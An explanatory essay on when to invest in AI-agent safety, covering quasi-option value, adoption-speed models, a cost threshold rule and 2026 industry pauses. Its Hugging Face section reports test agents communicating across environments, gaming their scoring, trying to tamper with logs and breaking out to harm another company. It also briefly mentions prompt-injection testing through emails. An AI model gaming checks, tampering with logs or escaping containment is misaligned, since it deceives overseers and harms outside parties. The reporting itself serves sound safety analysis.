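The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that a government could clear for farming. Suppose farming would bring in $80 million this decade and $120 million in the next, or $200 million in all. The standing forest is worth $20 million this decade. In the next, it is equally likely to be worth $300 million, if scientists find a valuable medicine there, or $40 million, if they don't. If the government had to make a final decision today, it would clear the forest, because keeping it is worth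 only $190 million on average.

But if the government waits a decade, it will know about the medicine. It can then keep the forest if it is worth $300 million, or clear it for $120 million of farming if it is poor. Waiting is worth $20 million plus the average of those two amounts, or $230 million, which is more than either immediate choice.

The OECD points out that delay achieves nothing if nobody learns anything in the meantime. It also notes that climate policy risks two irreversible losses, because governments can't recover money spent on cutting emissions and may not be able to reverse the warming if they don't spend it. With agents, "wait and see" can likewise mean delaying either safety spending or use. A regulator might postpone building an inspection centre to save money in case agents fall out of use, while a hospital might postpone giving agents access to medical records to avoid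 disclosures that nobody could undo. Both are waiting for information, but only the hospital's delay reduces the risk of harm.

### Whether to slow adoption or speed it up

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) used this kind of reasoning in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* to ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI. In their model, the technology raises growth but may turn out to cause a disaster. If it does, some industries using it cannot switch back, and the damage is greater if the technology is more capable. Society learns about the danger simply by waiting, since each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one.

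The worked example starts with a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. The chance that a disaster is still to come then falls to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40.

An industry should adopt the technology once the extra output outweighs the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster, so the least dangerous uses come first. In the example, half of the industries can't switch back, the damage is one to five times an industry's output, and the old technology improves by 2% a year. The best path reaches full adoption in about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and in almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption because it makes a disaster worse, and the output lost to a short delay is small compared with later gains. In industries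 where the damage would be small, faster improvement calls for faster adoption.

These figures show how the model works and are not a forecast for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people how to use the technology safely, which their model leaves out.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that people discover harms only by using the technology. Suppose full use of a technology brings $1 billion a year in benefits but has a 35% chance of also doing $3 billion a year in damage. The expected loss is $50 million a year. But if a year of full use would reveal any damage, and everyone could then stop, the second year would bring an expected gain of $650 million, making the expected gain over both years $600 million.

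If adopters can't stop using the technology, full adoption loses $100 million over the two years. Starting with half of the potential users has an expected gain of about $100 million, because if the technology is harmful, there is an even chance of finding out before the other half adopts it. Gans therefore favours some early adoption even when it is irreversible, provided the planner is only mildly pessimistic. An optimistic planner, who would otherwise have adopted the technology everywhere at once, should introduce it more gradually.

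Fisher and Hanemann (1985) had already drawn this distinction in *Quasi-Option Value*, in a dispute about land. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil, but biologists can study a forest's plants without clearing it. They thought that people could usually learn about environmental harms without developing the land. Even when development is the only way to learn, they added, the amount matters, since a single well may be enough.

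People learn about agents both by testing them and by seeing them in use. A researcher can hide instructions in an email and see whether an agent obeys them before the agent has any customers. But tests miss a lot, as VentureBeat's respondents found when AI features passed their tests and then failed in front of customers. Gans also points out that laboratory tests may not reveal harms that depend on how people change their behaviour. Testing one agent could not have shown that people would register 1.5 million of them on Moltbook.

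The two models differ on speed, but either could justify starting where mistakes do little harm. Acemoglu and Lensman propose letting low-risk industries adopt freely while temporarily barring high-risk ones. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage. Under either approach, agents might write adverts for several years before they are allowed to run a power station.

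### A threshold for acting now

A simple rule can help a company or government decide when to start building a particular protection, which neither model covers. Let C be the cost of the protection, H the harm each month without it, L the lead time in months, and p the probability that adoption will last.

Acting now costs C, whatever happens to agents. Waiting costs nothing if agents fade. If they last, the protection still costs C, and people suffer harm H in each of the L months before it is ready. The expected cost of waiting is therefore p × (C + HL), and acting now is cheaper if

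p > C / (C + HL)

For example, a protection costs $10 million and its absence does $1 million of harm a month.

| Lead time | Cost of waiting if agents last | Act now if the chance that they last is above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $13 million | 77% |
| 12 months | $22 million | 45% |
| 24 months | $34 million | 29% |
| 60 months | $70 million | 14% |

The Economist's figures on the hype cycle suggested a 40% to 50% chance that agents would become widely used. At 45%, it makes sense to start the protection that takes 24 months and postpone the one that takes three months. Someone who thinks agents will probably fade should still pay for the slow protection now, because if they are wrong, waiting would lead to two years of harm.

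### What the rule leaves out

Harm usually grows as more people use a technology. If the harm starts at $1 million a month and grows by 10% a month, waiting two years leads to about $88 million of harm, and the threshold for the 24-month protection falls from 29% to 10%. The threshold for the three-month protection barely changes.

The rule also assumes that people notice immediately when adoption has become durable. With the retention figures now available, they might notice six months late. That delay would add to the harm just as a longer lead time would, so the threshold for the three-month protection would fall from 77% to 53%.

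Other omissions favour waiting. Early work may not suit the agents that people eventually use. If half of it would need redoing, at a cost of $5 million, the threshold for the 24-month protection rises to 34%, and starting the three-month one early never pays. Some protections also have running costs, so a company that starts them a year early pays for an extra year. OpenAI's new safety monitoring, for example, adds about 20% to computing costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

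The answer also depends on who suffers the harm. A company that bears only a quarter of it would count $250,000 a month instead of $1 million, so it would start the 24-month protection only if agents had at least about a 63% chance of lasting. If the chance is 45%, the company will wait even though society as a whole would be better off if it started. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms similarly adopt too quickly because they ignore some of the damage to others.

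Preparing partially is often better than preparing fully now or waiting. Suppose an insurer can spend $2 million now on designing a policy and training staff, which cuts the lead time from 24 months to six and leaves $8 million to spend later if agents last. If agents have a 45% chance of lasting, the expected cost is $8.3 million, compared with $10 million for doing everything now and $15.3 million for waiting.

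A monthly average poorly represents a small chance of catastrophe. Nobody knows what value of H to use for a long nationwide power cut, and no later spending can undo the deaths it would cause.

### Users, permissions and ability

The rule works only for protections whose value depends on how many people use agents. The value of other protections depends on what users allow an agent to do, or on what the underlying model can do.

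| What creates the need | Protections | How useful an adoption forecast is |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | Insurance, public incident reporting, industry standards | Very useful, since these cost a lot to set up for a few users |
| Permissions that users grant | Access controls, logs of what the agent did | Somewhat useful, but even one user with a powerful agent needs them |
| Ability of the model | Alignment research, containment | Of little use, since the danger can arise before release |

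Insurers need claims data from many customers to set a sensible price, so offering a policy widely is hard to justify while agents are rare. But a standard may take years to agree on, so there is reason to start drafting it before agents are common.

A bookkeeper who lets an agent pay bills needs a spending limit and a record of each payment from the first day, even if no other firm has an agent. Companies can often add such controls quickly. They shouldn't wait for signs of wide adoption, because the deployment overhang means users could give agents much more freedom without any new model.

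Alignment research tries to make models do what their developers intend. Containment keeps a model from reaching outside systems while it is still being tested. Both become necessary when a model is capable enough to do damage, whether or not anyone wants to buy it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of an investigation by METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents were working in separate test environments but found a way to communicate. Within four hours they developed a way of cheating that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their answers, and tried to tamper with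 its logs.

These agents were taking part in an evaluation, not working for customers, so even a perfect forecast of how many businesses would use agents in 2031 would have given no warning. The relevant probability was that of a capable model escaping its test environment, which could be high even if nobody ever buys the model.

The incident also shows that learning in a laboratory is safe only if the laboratory can contain what it is studying. OpenAI discovered dangerous behaviour during testing, as regulators would hope, but the test itself harmed another company.

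The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had disclosed similar escapes and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst of them, ideally with independent researchers. Public incident reporting can grow with the number of users, but developers need their own internal reporting before they have any users.

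### Research that takes years

Forecasting when models will become dangerous is at least as hard as forecasting adoption. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that we are "nearsighted" about distant threats. Someone who works on a threat decades ahead may choose the wrong problem, or solve one that others would have solved anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

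Other work is more valuable when done early. Correcting a field's direction early prevents more wasted effort, and people who train early have longer to use their skills and recruit others. Some research also has to be done in sequence, though Ord was least certain about this reason for starting early because he did not know how many years ahead such research had to begin. He suggested that early work on growing or redirecting the field could be worth ten times as much as later work. His multiples are guesses, but they support spending some of a safety budget now and some later.

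Ord's case for postponing specific research is much weaker for containment now than it was in 2014, because researchers can study agents that have escaped instead of imagining how one might.

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives an 80% probability that transformative AI is between three and 100 years away, with a median arrival date of 2038. He argues that we can't wait for this uncertainty to clear, because it will probably last until such AI arrives. He recommends that governments do more to prepare for an early arrival, while some people continue with slower work such as training researchers and founding new fields. On this view, a government might pay for better containment this year and also fund doctoral students who won't finish until 2031.

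### Early mistakes and late repairs

Acting early can do harm as well as waste money. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing advanced AI, warns that governments that act with little information may stifle innovation or lock in bad rules. For example, a rule made in 2023 that required a person to approve every action an agent took would have suited AutoGPT, but today it would prevent experienced programmers from supervising agents the way many now prefer, which is to let the agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong.

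Rules made later can draw on more experience, but that experience may come from people's deaths. Congress passed an effective steamboat law only after decades of explosions, and regulators halted American gene therapy trials after patients fell ill.

*Radical Optionality* recommends building the capacity to govern AI now, since governments will need it whether they later choose strict rules or loose ones. Experts who can inspect a model, for instance, are useful under almost any law. Gans similarly argues for investing in ways to limit harm, which he compares to insurance. A business with good backups loses less when an agent deletes the wrong files. Such investments also reduce the need to learn about every danger in advance, so regulators have less reason to speed up adoption in order to learn or, in some cases, to delay it.

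An early safety rule may be much better than none, even if it later needs rewriting. In August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules because most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. But the old rules had defined a "Critical" level of hacking ability, which gave OpenAI a standard for judging its new Astra model.

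### What companies and governments did in 2026

OpenAI temporarily slowed the scaling of its models that summer. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. The slowdown included a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

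Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, and The Next Web reports that it cited a 186-page risk report. Axios noted that neither company was stopping development, though both were releasing some models to selected partners first. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

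OpenAI paused after failures, while Amodei describes Anthropic's delay as a precaution. Either kind of pause can help if engineers use the time to finish protections, but the delay alone may achieve little. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days.

In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) found only one formal framework written specifically for agents, which Singapore released in January. More general rules also apply to the companies that build the models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company intends to meet California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice.

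In the United States, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, Reuters reported on 3 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard to apply. Hiring auditors first could make sense if finding good ones takes longer than writing the standards, but their first reports may be hard to compare.

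Most of these measures apply to companies that develop models. A building firm that gives an agent access to its bank account still has to arrange much of its own protection. Gartner advises organisations to pay for governance and identity systems before they expand their use of agents. An identity system records which agent is acting and what it is allowed to access. Gartner also recommends tools that detect when an agent has failed without any obvious error, but warns that the market is immature and many tools cover only part of what a company needs.

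Gartner gives this advice while expecting companies to cancel many agent projects. The two positions are consistent if the controls remain useful after the projects end. A company that drops its invoicing agent can use the same identity system for the next agent it tries, but it would probably have to throw away safety checks written only for invoices.
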